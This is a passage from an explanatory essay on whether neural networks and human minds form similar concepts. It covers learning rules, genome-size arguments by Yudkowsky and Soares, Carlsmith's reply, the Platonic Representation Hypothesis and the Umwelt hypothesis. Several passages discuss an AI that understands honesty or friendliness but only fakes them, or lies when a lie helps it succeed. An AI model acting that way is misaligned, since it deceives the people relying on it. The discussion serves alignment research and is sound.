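| Strong Hebbian | close to 0 | positive | no clear hierarchy |
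| Strong anti-Hebbian | close to 0 | negative | only broad groups in the same training time |

Many of these rules reached zero training error, but only some led to learning that resembled children's. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animate and inanimate, before finer ones. Their knowledge can change in sudden stages, and they sometimes form false beliefs that they can't have picked up from experience, such as that worms have bones. Gradient descent, contrastive Hebbian learning and moderate versions of the other rules reproduced all three patterns, but very strong Hebbian learning did not.

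Cao and colleagues then trained the networks to assign a new property to the oak and tested which other items they extended it to. Early in training by gradient descent, a network extended the property to every item, and later mainly to the oak's close relatives. With γ = 1 and η = −0.001, a network learned to represent close relatives such as oak and pine as opposites, and the way it extended the property did not follow the hierarchy even at the end of training. As with the two maps of four animals, systems that gave the same answers on everything they had learned could give different answers about something new.

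The study shows that a learning rule can affect representations by itself. However, gradient descent is at the centre of the region that resembles human development, so the result gives no reason to think that gradient descent in particular leads to inhuman concepts. It also doesn't show that the brain uses gradient descent, because several other rules fit the same findings. The networks were very simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear units. Cao and colleagues add that Hebbian learning might do better if the inputs had a hierarchy, as they would if the input for a robin resembled the input for a canary.

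### One lifetime, one training run

Animals have to survive while they learn. Zador imagines a species that has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth and a competitor that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive that month. This pressure favours innate representations of anything that stays the same from one generation to the next. A fruit-eating animal might look for trees by instinct but have to learn where the local fruit trees are. Humans have an unusually long childhood, so they can leave more to learning than most animals.

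A network doesn't die if it performs badly early in training. Developers care mainly about how it performs at the end, so it can start from random weights and form its representations slowly.

Human minds and neural networks also differ in what happens after training. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories. These models retain information from their training data but not from a conversation they had yesterday. People who can form long-term memories need representations that can take in new facts for decades, but a model whose weights no longer change has less need for them.

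Yudkowsky and Soares also point to a limit on how many steps in a row these models can compute before producing each piece of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers, each with about four steps that must happen in order, which allows about 500 steps in total. For a longer chain of reasoning, the model has to produce text and then use it as input. Their "wild guess" is that this limit favours a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns, along with some deeper ones. They made the guess about the models of 2024 and thought that those of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

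### The argument from the narrow genome

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the small size of the genome that AI systems will not end up with minds like ours. In their main example, our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends, but the genome was too small to hold complete instructions for faking friendship. Evolution produced people who really cared about their friends because that was simpler. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without the caring. They conclude that gradient descent would not produce human minds even if the training environment exactly matched that of our ancestors.

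Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples also show that a narrow genome does not guarantee a human-like result. Lions evolved through a similar bottleneck, yet male lions often kill other lions' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution would almost certainly give different results if it started again from something like a jellyfish.

The difference in storage is easy to calculate. DNA has four letters, so each base takes 2 bits:

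3 billion bases × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 MB

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and at 2 bytes each they take up

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

The model's file is therefore about 1,080 times larger than the genome's, but in both cases file size gives only an upper limit on learned information. The model would take up the same 810 GB before training, when its weights were random. Engineers can often store a trained model with fewer bits per weight and lose little performance, and Shuvaev and colleagues rebuilt a good digit classifier from 322 times fewer parameters. Much of the genome is repetitive, and the rest has to build other organs as well as the brain.

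Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument about the rate of learning. They estimate that natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the genome per generation, whereas gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter after each batch of text. Gradient descent can very likely store many more specific patterns than natural selection can, though the factor of 1,080 doesn't measure how many more.

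Yudkowsky makes a broader claim about concepts in item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI that he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He suspects, for example, that the thoughts of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not translate well into human ones even if researchers could read its weights. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth takes this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world's structure leads many kinds of learner to the same high-level concepts.

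In item 32, Yudkowsky argues that words reveal only the surface of human thought, so no dataset can contain what lies underneath. This is a good reason not to expect a language model to copy the whole process of human thinking, but a weaker reason to expect it to have different concepts, since people also learn many concepts from what others say.

Item 21 seems to conflict with this. According to Yudkowsky, questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer, because a learner with false beliefs makes bad predictions and gets corrected. He thinks nothing similar corrects a learner's goals. Both items can be true, since two systems could make the same correct predictions with different concepts. But the argument from the narrow genome then seems stronger for motives than for concepts. A learner can behave in a friendly way whether it cares or is only faking, but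 in either case it will make mistakes if it can't tell a friend from an enemy.

### Which human process resembles training?

The file-size comparison compares a genome with a network's weights, but a genome is more like the code that sets up training. The brain's connections are the closest thing a person has to trained weights.

| Role | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learner | genome | training code |
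| Stores what it has learned | connections between neurons | weights |
| Handles the current situation | firing of neurons | activity of units |

The difference in storage reverses when we compare Llama with adult brains instead of genomes. Based on Shuvaev and colleagues' estimate, listing the cortex's connections would take at least 125,000 GB, about 150 times as much as Llama's weights. That number is no better as a measure of learned information, but it suggests that adults can store many specific patterns despite their small genomes.

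In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the genome, and most of what that generation learned disappears. Neural network developers instead put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result.

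Humans partly escape the loss through culture. Pope calculates that even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He is arguing against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly jump as human abilities did, but the calculation is also relevant to how people acquire concepts. People learn concepts such as money and traffic lights during their lifetimes, often from language, rather than inheriting them through their genes. A language model's training resembles this learning more than it resembles natural selection.

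Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people who dismiss human evolution because gradient descent has a wider bottleneck are ignoring our only example of one optimization process producing a general intelligence. Pope replies that we can learn nothing about AI from an example if its result depended on a mechanism that AI training lacks. Pope's position is more convincing for representations, because researchers can examine what gradient descent learns instead of inferring it from a single case. But the genome still affects what people learn by determining their senses, their rewards and how their neural connections change, and developers choose quite different settings for networks. So there are still reasons to expect different representations when we compare training with a human lifetime instead of with evolution.

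Some critics argue that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose the data and the behaviour to reward. These critics see dogs as a hopeful example because they evolved to get on with people. The analogy supports the idea that developers can influence what a network represents by choosing what it learns from. However, breeders select dogs for their behaviour, and a dog can behave as its owner wants without sharing the owner's concept of good behaviour. Gradient descent makes finer changes than breeding because it adjusts individual weights, but it also rewards outputs without specifying how the network should produce them.

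### Learning to predict people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which has no equivalent in natural selection. In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this text plausibly gives models many human-like representations early in training. To predict what people write, a model has to learn what they mean by words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness". Evolution, by contrast, could not direct human motives at genetic fitness because, until recently, nobody had that concept.

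Carlsmith adds that researchers often find understandable representations inside language models, though he warns that researchers are more likely to notice those they understand. He argues that we should judge how human-like a system is by its overall behaviour, including in new situations, and that different internal circuits don't matter much. This may be the right standard for deciding whether a system is safe to use, but it can't establish whether two systems share a representation, because testing them on new inputs still only compares their behaviour, on a larger set of inputs.

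In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general idea by imagining an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She has to know each of them as an individual, but she doesn't need to get drunk herself. If she did, she might confuse one with another, and her predictions would get worse.

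People often predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. To guess how an angry friend will act, someone might let themselves feel a little angry. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this works because both people have the same kind of brain. A language model starts without that similarity and has to learn about many different people from scratch, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to find another way to predict them.

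This is a good argument against assuming that a model feels angry because it can write an angry letter. It is much weaker against Carlsmith's claim about concepts, because the actress needs to understand drunkenness very well. She must tell a drunk person from a tired one and predict how another drink would change each customer. Similarly, a model that predicts what people write about honesty has to draw the line between honesty and dishonesty roughly where they do, at least in cases where it affects the text. The model might still arrange the information differently inside, and finding out whether it does requires experiments on language models.

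Having a concept is different from being motivated by it. A skilled con artist needs an accurate concept of honesty to know what will sound honest, but doesn't want to be honest. Carlsmith accepts this distinction. He thinks learning human concepts early makes them more likely to shape a model's motives, but he also finds it quite plausible that those motives will be strange.

Researchers could test whether a model has a human concept of honesty by checking whether it separates honest from misleading statements where people would, including in unfamiliar cases such as a true statement meant to deceive. To find out whether honesty motivates the model, they would instead have to see what it does when a lie would help it succeed. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, as a con artist would. It could also tell the truth reliably while its concept of honesty groups cases quite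 differently from ours.

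## The case that capable systems converge

Evolution, childhood and gradient descent are very different processes, but the systems they shape all have to deal with the same world. The fact that wolves hunt in packs is the same whether a system learns it from photographs, books or direct observation. Huh and colleagues think this shared world matters more as networks improve. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data.

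"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that capable neural networks are converging on a shared model of which events in the world tend to occur together. Photographs and sentences are both partial records of those events, so on this view a network that learns from enough of them can work out what produced them. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things on a wall.

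Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, just as all happy families are alike in the first line of Tolstoy's novel. Huh and colleagues add the claim that this shared representation reflects the world itself. But networks could also agree because of a shared flaw in their data. If they all learned from photographs in which wolves stand in snow, for example, they might all represent wolves as part of a winter scene.

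### More tasks, fewer representations

Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a system must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. For example, a system with a single unit can only place the mouse, horse, minnow and tuna in a row. It can do a sorting task if one cut through the row separates the two groups.

| What the system must do | Orders that work |
|---|---|
| nothing | 24 |
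| separate mammals from fish | 8 |
| also separate the animal that burrows (mouse) from the rest | 4 |
| also separate the animal that lives in the sea (tuna) from the rest | 2 |

The two remaining orders are mouse, horse, minnow, tuna and its reverse. Reversing the order doesn't change the distances, so a researcher would normally count the two as one representation.

But the tasks determine only the order of the animals. One system could place them at 0, 1, 4 and 5, and another at 0, 4, 5 and 9. The horse's nearest neighbour is the mouse in the first system and the minnow in the second, although both systems do all three tasks perfectly.

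The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the smaller its set of solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they contrast sorting photographs into a thousand kinds of object with telling apart two simple shapes on a grey background, which far more networks can do. They define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first can also solve the second, so the principle is, as they say, a tautology.

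By definition, adding tasks cannot increase the number of solutions that perform all of them, but the remaining solutions need not be similar. Even if only two were left, they could have little in common. Cao and Yamins use historical evidence to argue for similarity. Engineers tried many ways of recognizing objects that failed, and the designs that worked resembled the visual system. Similarly, fins evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals. The engineering example is weaker evidence than the fins because engineers had borrowed some ideas from the brain.

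A more direct test is to vary the difficulty of the task. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues did this with recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. On harder tasks, networks with different random starting weights developed more similar patterns of activity over time, even though their weights became more different. The principle predicts this if a hard task fixes the computation but leaves many sets of weights that can carry it out.

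### Larger networks and simpler fits

Huh and colleagues also expect larger networks to agree with each other more than smaller ones do. A small network may be unable to reach the best representation, and two small networks can fall short of it in different ways. For instance, the single-unit system can't separate both small animals from large ones and mammals from fish, because both cuts would have to divide the same row in the middle. A system with two units can do both. If one representation is best for a task, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach it, whatever their design.

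However, the second unit also lets the system again place the four animals at the corners of a rectangle of any shape, as systems A and B did earlier, and more units would allow much stranger arrangements. Huh and colleagues therefore need to explain why a network with a billion weights wouldn't settle on something needlessly complicated. They propose that networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Developers often encourage it by penalizing large weights, but it seems to exist even without a penalty.

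Cao and Yamins give nearly the opposite advice about size. They think networks are most useful as models of the brain when they are just large enough for the task, because a shortage of units constrains them. Both positions can be right only if the preference for simplicity restricts large networks about as much as the shortage of units restricts small ones. So the argument from size depends heavily on the argument from simplicity.

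What counts as simple also depends on the learner. Representing numbers as points on a few circles is apparently a simple way for a small transformer to add modulo 59, but few people would find it simple. A preference for simplicity could therefore make networks converge with one another but not with people.

### The 2024 measurements

To test whether more capable networks represent images more similarly, Huh and colleagues compared 78 existing vision networks. They counted how many of the 19 image classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark each network solved, treating a task as solved if the network scored at least 80 per cent of the best network's score. They then gave every network the same 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset and calculated mutual nearest-neighbour scores from each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. Networks that solved many tasks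 represented the photographs more similarly to one another than networks that solved few did.

However, the networks differed in more than ability. Forty-nine of them had the same fairly small design, ResNet-18, but had learned from different sets of images, some of them synthetic. Only 17 were vision transformers, a design that can be much larger. The weak networks may have disagreed partly because their training images were so different, and the strong ones may have agreed partly because they had learned from similar photographs. The comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of ability.

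The more surprising experiment compared vision networks with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to the vision networks and the captions to the language models. They tested whether both kinds of model place the same items near each other. For example, if a vision network places a picture of a lighthouse near pictures of certain harbours, a language model that agrees with it would place the lighthouse's caption near the captions of those harbours.

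Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. The similarity was highest for CLIP models, which are vision networks trained to match images to captions, but it fell when those models were trained further to classify images.

Even so, the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. That means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two networks that chose neighbours at random would score

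10 / 1,023 ≈ 0.01

so the agreement is well above chance, but more than eight neighbours in ten still differ. The score is also somewhat generous, because the researchers compared many pairs of layers and kept the best match, an effect that other researchers tried to correct in a 2026 recalibration of the scores. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

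They also survey experiments on whether one network can use another's representation. In model stitching, researchers attach the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a simple linear layer between them. Lenc and Vedaldi found that this worked for a vision network trained to recognize objects and another trained to recognize scenes. Merullo and colleagues connected a vision network to a language model in much the same way, and the combination could describe images and answer questions about them. This is good evidence that the networks hold compatible information. But a linear layer could also join systems A and B, which had no nearest neighbours in common, so stitching does not show that two networks group things the same way.

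### When a picture and a sentence carry the same information

For one kind of network, Huh and colleagues can say exactly what the shared representation would be. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If it learns this perfectly, its similarity for two observations a and b is

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

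where P(a, b) is the chance that the two occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the chances of each one separately. Suppose wolves appear in 1 per cent of scenes, snow in 10 per cent, and both in 0.5 per cent. If wolves and snow were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.1 per cent. The ratio is 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6.

Suppose one learner sees the scenes and another reads about them. If each event has one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, both learners will count the same co-occurrences. Both will arrive at 1.6 for this pair and agree on every other pair, so their representations will have the same geometry.

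Real captions leave out some of what a picture shows. "A wolf at dawn," for example, doesn't mention the snow. Huh and colleagues treat this difference in information as the most immediate objection to their hypothesis. A photograph can't express a belief in freedom of speech, and a description may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They accept that systems receiving fundamentally different information can't converge on the same representation.

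"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests a weaker version of the convergence claim, in which two systems agree only up to a limit set by the information they share and the capacity of each. To test this, the researchers had a language model shorten very detailed image captions to various lengths. The longer the caption, the better the language models' representations matched those of the vision networks. The result supports the weaker version, but it also implies that two very capable systems could remain quite different if their senses gave them different information.

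Huh and colleagues don't expect every system to converge. A network that only predicts protein structures or keeps a car in its lane may do better with shortcuts that are useless for anything else. They also note that robotics has not yet shown as much convergence as vision and language.

### What any predictor must keep

The natural abstraction hypothesis supports a similar conclusion, based on which information is worth keeping. Most details of an object affect only its immediate surroundings. Someone across the street from a dog is affected by its presence and its barking, but not by the exact position of each hair. A system with limited memory should keep the few facts that still matter at a distance and discard the rest. If those facts are the same for every predictor, people and machines should independently arrive at many of the same concepts.

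*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a more exact version. A natural latent is a hidden variable that meets two conditions. The first is that once you know the variable, learning about one part of the world gives you no more information about the other parts. The second is that you can work out the variable from different parts of the world separately.

For example, suppose a system sees the front half of an animal and must predict the back half using only a short summary of what it saw. Either half is enough to tell whether the animal is a dog or a cat. If the summary didn't specify the species, it would omit information from the front half that helps predict the back half. So a summary that includes everything useful must specify the species. This argument doesn't depend on whether the system is made of neurons or was trained by gradient descent, so it might apply to both people and networks.

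But the argument applies only where such a variable exists. You can't tell from a dandelion's roots or leaves that it is a weed, because that depends on what the gardener wants. The argument also assumes that the system needs to predict the back half. Animals with different senses and needs may have to predict different things, which is the starting point of an ecological objection to convergence. *Natural Latents* also notes that even when two systems share a natural latent, they still have to find out which of their words refer to it.

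### Electrons, tools and effort

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth attributes most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to one difference in belief, about natural abstraction. He thinks most human concepts probably have a reasonably short translation into the concepts of a powerful AI. He considers a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe entirely reasonable if they don't, because developers could not reliably give such a system a goal or an instruction in human terms. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

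Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than his earlier phrase "utterly alien". He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the natural world any good predictor must deal with. He expects a worse match for concepts that concern possible actions, perhaps including the concept of a tool. He thinks the largest differences would be in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, among which he includes human values. Whether something is "easy to understand", for example, depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI might have no equivalent of mental effort. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them.

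One commenter objected that predicting people requires modeling what goes on inside them, so an AI that predicts people well should represent their values too. This is similar to Carlsmith's point about honesty. But an AI may use a concept learned this way more narrowly than a person would. It could learn that people find long division hard and never apply the idea of difficulty to its own problems, whereas a person uses the same concept for both.

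Huh and colleagues' experiments used photographs of scenes and captions of pictures. Both mostly concern the observable world, where Yudkowsky also expects some agreement, so the scores do little to settle his disagreement with Wentworth.

### What a capable agent has to know

An agent that acts in the world also has to know what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for simple environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of the chance that a given action in one state will lead to another.

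The proof recovers these chances from the agent's choices. For example, a robot might face a door that opens 30 per cent of the time when pushed, and have to bet on whether it will open more than twice in the next ten pushes. A competent robot bets that it will, which has a 62 per cent chance of being right. If the threshold rises to three, the robot should switch and bet that the door will open three times at most, which has a 65 per cent chance. The point at which it switches shows roughly how often the door opens. With enough of these choices, anyone can work out the 30 per cent figure, even if the robot never stored it anywhere obvious.

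In general, suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. The error in the recovered estimate of a probability P is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models. But an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that a model cannot be recovered from its choices.

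Richens and Everitt published a related result in 2024, showing that an agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. For example, a sailor who only pursues new goals in familiar waters can get by with knowing that a low barometer reading goes with storms. But if the sailor must also cope when someone tampers with the barometer, he has to know that the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

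These theorems support part of the case for convergence, because all sufficiently capable agents in one environment must have learned nearly the same facts about it. They don't show that the agents organize those facts in the same way. Richens and colleagues infer the world model from the agent's choices, not its internal activity, and do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof also assumes a fixed list of states that the agent can observe, but much of the dispute over whether machines have human concepts is about whether they would divide the world into those states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result still holds for agents that see only part of their environment.

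### From similar behaviour to similar structure

Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, examines the internal structure of transducers, which are systems with hidden states that take in actions and give out observations. One example alternates between 0 and 1 as long as the user chooses "continue", and freezes for a step when the user chooses "stay". It needs only two hidden states. A four-state version can behave identically, and merging its states in pairs turns it into the two-state version, so these two systems share a common core.

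Cifuentes shows that similar behaviour does not guarantee even an approximately shared core for transducers in general, because some behaviours have implementations whose structures remain far apart. There is a guarantee for linear transducers, whose hidden states are lists of numbers that each action and observation transforms by a linear map. If their behaviour is close enough to a given pattern, the smallest systems that produce it all map onto a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar guarantee holds, under mild conditions, for systems in which the last state, action and observation determine the next state.

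Cifuentes takes this as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis if networks contain such structures. Researchers have found partial evidence of the second kind in language-model-style networks, but no experiment has found linear transducers in them. Also, the smallest linear systems for a behaviour match only up to an invertible linear map. Systems A and B differed by such a map, so two systems can meet this guarantee and still have a nearest-neighbour score of zero.

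Yamins and Nayebi derive a closer match from the shape of the units' responses. A ReLU puts a bend in a unit's response at zero. A linear map can stretch or mix responses, but an invertible one can't remove a bend. If a linear map relates two networks both before and after the bends, the bends must therefore fall in the same places, and each unit that the task uses must have a counterpart in the other network. The guaranteed share of matching units is

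units the task forces the layer to use / units in the layer

If a task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60 per cent must match. Here, the number of units a task requires measures its difficulty.

They also prove that agreement at the last layer forces agreement at earlier ones, and conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. But the conditions are demanding, because the networks must have no redundant units and training must avoid certain rare settings of the weights where the theorem fails. Yamins and Nayebi say that both assumptions still need testing. The last layers must also be related by a linear map, at least approximately. Giving the same answers doesn't ensure this, since two networks can both identify a wolf correctly while one ranks "dog" second and the other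 "snowplough".

Yamins and Nayebi's theory covers systems that solve the same task. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes the bolder claim that systems with different tasks also converge. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement between such systems, and they think the hypothesis rests mostly on experiments for now.

### From other networks to people

Many researchers now accept that neural networks often come to resemble one another. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) include common representations among the regularities that they think make such a theory possible. Networks learn about the same world, but they also have other things in common that could help explain the resemblance. Most are trained with gradient descent, many have similar designs, and their training data often overlap.

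Two networks with the same strong bias will usually match each other but rarely match a person with a different bias, as in the earlier example with three possible solutions. However closely the networks agree, a researcher can't infer from this which solution people favour.

Huh and colleagues also caution that networks might become more alike, and more like people, because of what developers choose to build, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. Developers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do, and they keep the designs that suit existing computer chips.

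Studies of the brain give more direct evidence. Yamins and Nayebi review research on vision, hearing and language in which networks that perform better also tend to predict brain activity better. In vision, early layers best predict early visual areas, and later layers best predict later ones. This ordering is hard to explain as luck. However, much of this work relies on linear predictivity, which can be high in one direction between network and brain and low in the other.

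*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes a rival explanation for the match between brains and vision networks. They may agree because they process similar natural images, because both have to sort objects into categories, and because many networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture. The agreement would still be real, but there would be little reason to expect it in networks with other data, tasks or designs. To tell the explanations apart, the paper proposes keeping the images and design fixed, varying how the conditions that networks experience change, and checking whether their match with the brain changes too.

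Huh and colleagues' study of colour illustrates how hard it is to separate the influence of the world from that of people. They compared how language models arrange colours with an arrangement based on which colours occur together in photographs. Both roughly matched CIELAB, a colour system designed so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different to people. But human vision influenced both sources, since people wrote the text and cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. Training a network on a meadow as a bee sees it, including ultraviolet, would better test whether the world alone leads learners to the human arrangement.

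Cao and Yamins expect a network to resemble the brain only to the extent that the two perform the same tasks with the same resources. They also allow that evolution may have had several good solutions available and settled on one by accident, in which case researchers could not tell from the task which one the brain uses. These qualifications are sensible, but they make the contravariance principle difficult to refute. Researchers can attribute any resemblance to the task being hard enough, and any mismatch to the task being too easy or the resources too different. They would need to measure a task's difficulty before comparing the systems, and Yamins and Nayebi list developing such measures as future work.

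## The view that representations match where constraints overlap

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends Cao and Yamins's point about shared tasks and resources to animals and networks in general. An Umwelt, a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, is the part of the world that a system can sense and act on and has a use for. A bee's Umwelt includes the ultraviolet light that flowers reflect, which people can't see, but not the colour red.

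According to the hypothesis, a system's Umwelt determines its representations. An animal's Umwelt depends on its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, and a network's depends on its design, training data and objective. Two systems should have similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap, so most pairs should match only partly. For instance, two people represent faces as different from other objects, but they may represent particular faces differently. A person's representations should have much less in common with a fly's.

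More visual detail is not always better for an animal. People see fine detail only at the centre of their gaze, and Bosch and colleagues note that processing the whole visual field that finely would take a brain about ten times as large. An animal dodging a fast-approaching predator may do better with a blurry image it can process quickly.

The mouse, horse, minnow and tuna show how two different arrangements can both be best. System A places mammals and fish 4 units apart but small and large animals only 1 unit apart, and system B does the reverse. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs each unit, and that a system has only enough energy for one large gap. A cut halfway across a gap then puts an animal on the wrong side with probability

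error = Φ(−gap / 2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The error is 31 per cent for a gap of 1 and 2 per cent for a gap of 4. A heron can swallow a mouse or a minnow but not a horse or a tuna, so it does better with system B. A fishmonger, who sells fish of any size but no mammals, does better with system A. Neither arrangement is a failed attempt at the other.

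### Agreement within a human niche

Bosch and colleagues use the hypothesis to reinterpret the evidence for convergence. Vision networks learn from photographs people took of human surroundings, and often from categories people named. Many process a picture in stages, partly to imitate the visual system. Most studies also rely on a few collections of still, fairly low-resolution images.

The brain recordings also cover a narrow range of viewing conditions. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a widely used collection of brain scans, participants kept their eyes on the centre of each picture, whereas people normally look around. Networks with different designs and objectives may therefore still share a human Umwelt, the world as humans perceive it. Their agreement with one another and with brains may only reflect the small range of possible systems that researchers have sampled.

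*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also rejects the conclusion that shared structure must reflect a fundamental level of reality. It proposes separating structure that any learner would find from structure that appears because people on Earth produced all the data. For example, human writing links night with sleep because people sleep at night. Several language models could learn the same link even though it doesn't hold for owls.

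This explanation is plausible, but we would see much the same agreement so far if convergence were universal. Distinguishing these possibilities requires systems from outside the human niche, such as networks trained on non-human images. Some agreement already extends beyond people, since mice also have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. Bosch and colleagues accept the standard explanation that such neurons describe natural images efficiently when energy is limited. That constraint applies to animals with very different lives.

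### Noise or adaptation?

If there is a single best representation, systems should differ mainly because some lack capacity or training. In the Anna Karenina scenario, each weak network is weak in its own way, so its differences from the others look like noise. If there are instead many local optima, the differences should follow a pattern and help the systems that have them.

Bosch and colleagues find such patterns in humans. Learning to read produces a brain area that responds to written words, and adults who played a lot of Pokémon as children have an area that responds to the characters. Networks also differ from people in consistent ways, for example by relying more on texture to recognize objects.

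However, a regular difference isn't necessarily useful. Bosch and colleagues list colour blindness as a systematic difference, but that doesn't show that it helps anyone. If a hundred networks were all too small to make the same distinction, they would also differ from larger networks in a regular way. To show that a difference is an adaptation, researchers would need evidence that each system does its own tasks better with its own representation than with the other's, as the heron does with system B.

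Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, offer a way to explain regular differences without giving up convergence. They argue that both brains and networks need compact descriptions that predict well. A shortcut such as "wolves stand in snow" is compact, but it needs a correction for every new setting where it fails, a cost they call an "exception tax". Suppose the shortcut takes 10 bits to store plus 5 bits of corrections per new setting, while a description of the wolf's shape takes 40 bits and works everywhere. The shape is cheaper when

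10 + 5n > 40

or after more than six new settings. Systems that meet enough variety should therefore end up with representations that hold across settings. Dittrich and Kinne attribute the remaining differences to resources, such as the tighter limits on a brain's energy.

This answer brings the two accounts closer together. If it is right, a system's representations depend on the variety it encounters and the resources it has, and Bosch and colleagues count both as parts of its Umwelt.

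### Eyes that evolved more than once

Evolution offers evidence from systems that no human designed. In *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (2009), Dan-Eric Nilsson argues that natural selection acts on eyes through the behaviour they guide, and that animals acquired visual tasks one after another. The first was sensing how bright the surroundings were, and later ones involved comparing light from different parts of a scene.

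Nilsson identifies four innovations that made efficient eyes possible: good light-sensitive pigments, a dark screen that blocks light from some directions, folded membranes that hold more pigment, and focusing optics. The physics of light makes each useful to almost any animal that needs to see. This helps explain why octopuses and mammals separately evolved camera-like eyes.

But one problem can have several solutions. Vertebrate photoreceptors enlarge their light-catching membrane in a structure built from a cilium, a hair-like part of the cell. Invertebrate photoreceptors use microvilli, tiny finger-like projections, according to *Functional Genomics of the Retina to Elucidate its Construction and Deconstruction*.

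Chitons, a group of armoured molluscs, show that history can affect which solution evolves. Quanta Magazine's *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) reports that chitons evolved visual systems four separate times. Some lineages have simple eyespots, while others have shell eyes with lenses. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Unraveling the Mystery of Chiton Visual Systems*, the kind that evolved seems to have depended partly on how many slits the shell already had.

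Vision has evolved repeatedly, which supports the idea that shared demands produce similar solutions. The two kinds of chiton eye support the idea that there are several local optima. They are weaker evidence that each kind suits a different way of life, because the number of slits may have had nothing to do with what the animals needed to see. Eyes only supply information, though, and two animals with similar eyes may organize it differently.

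### Two routes to a similar brain circuit

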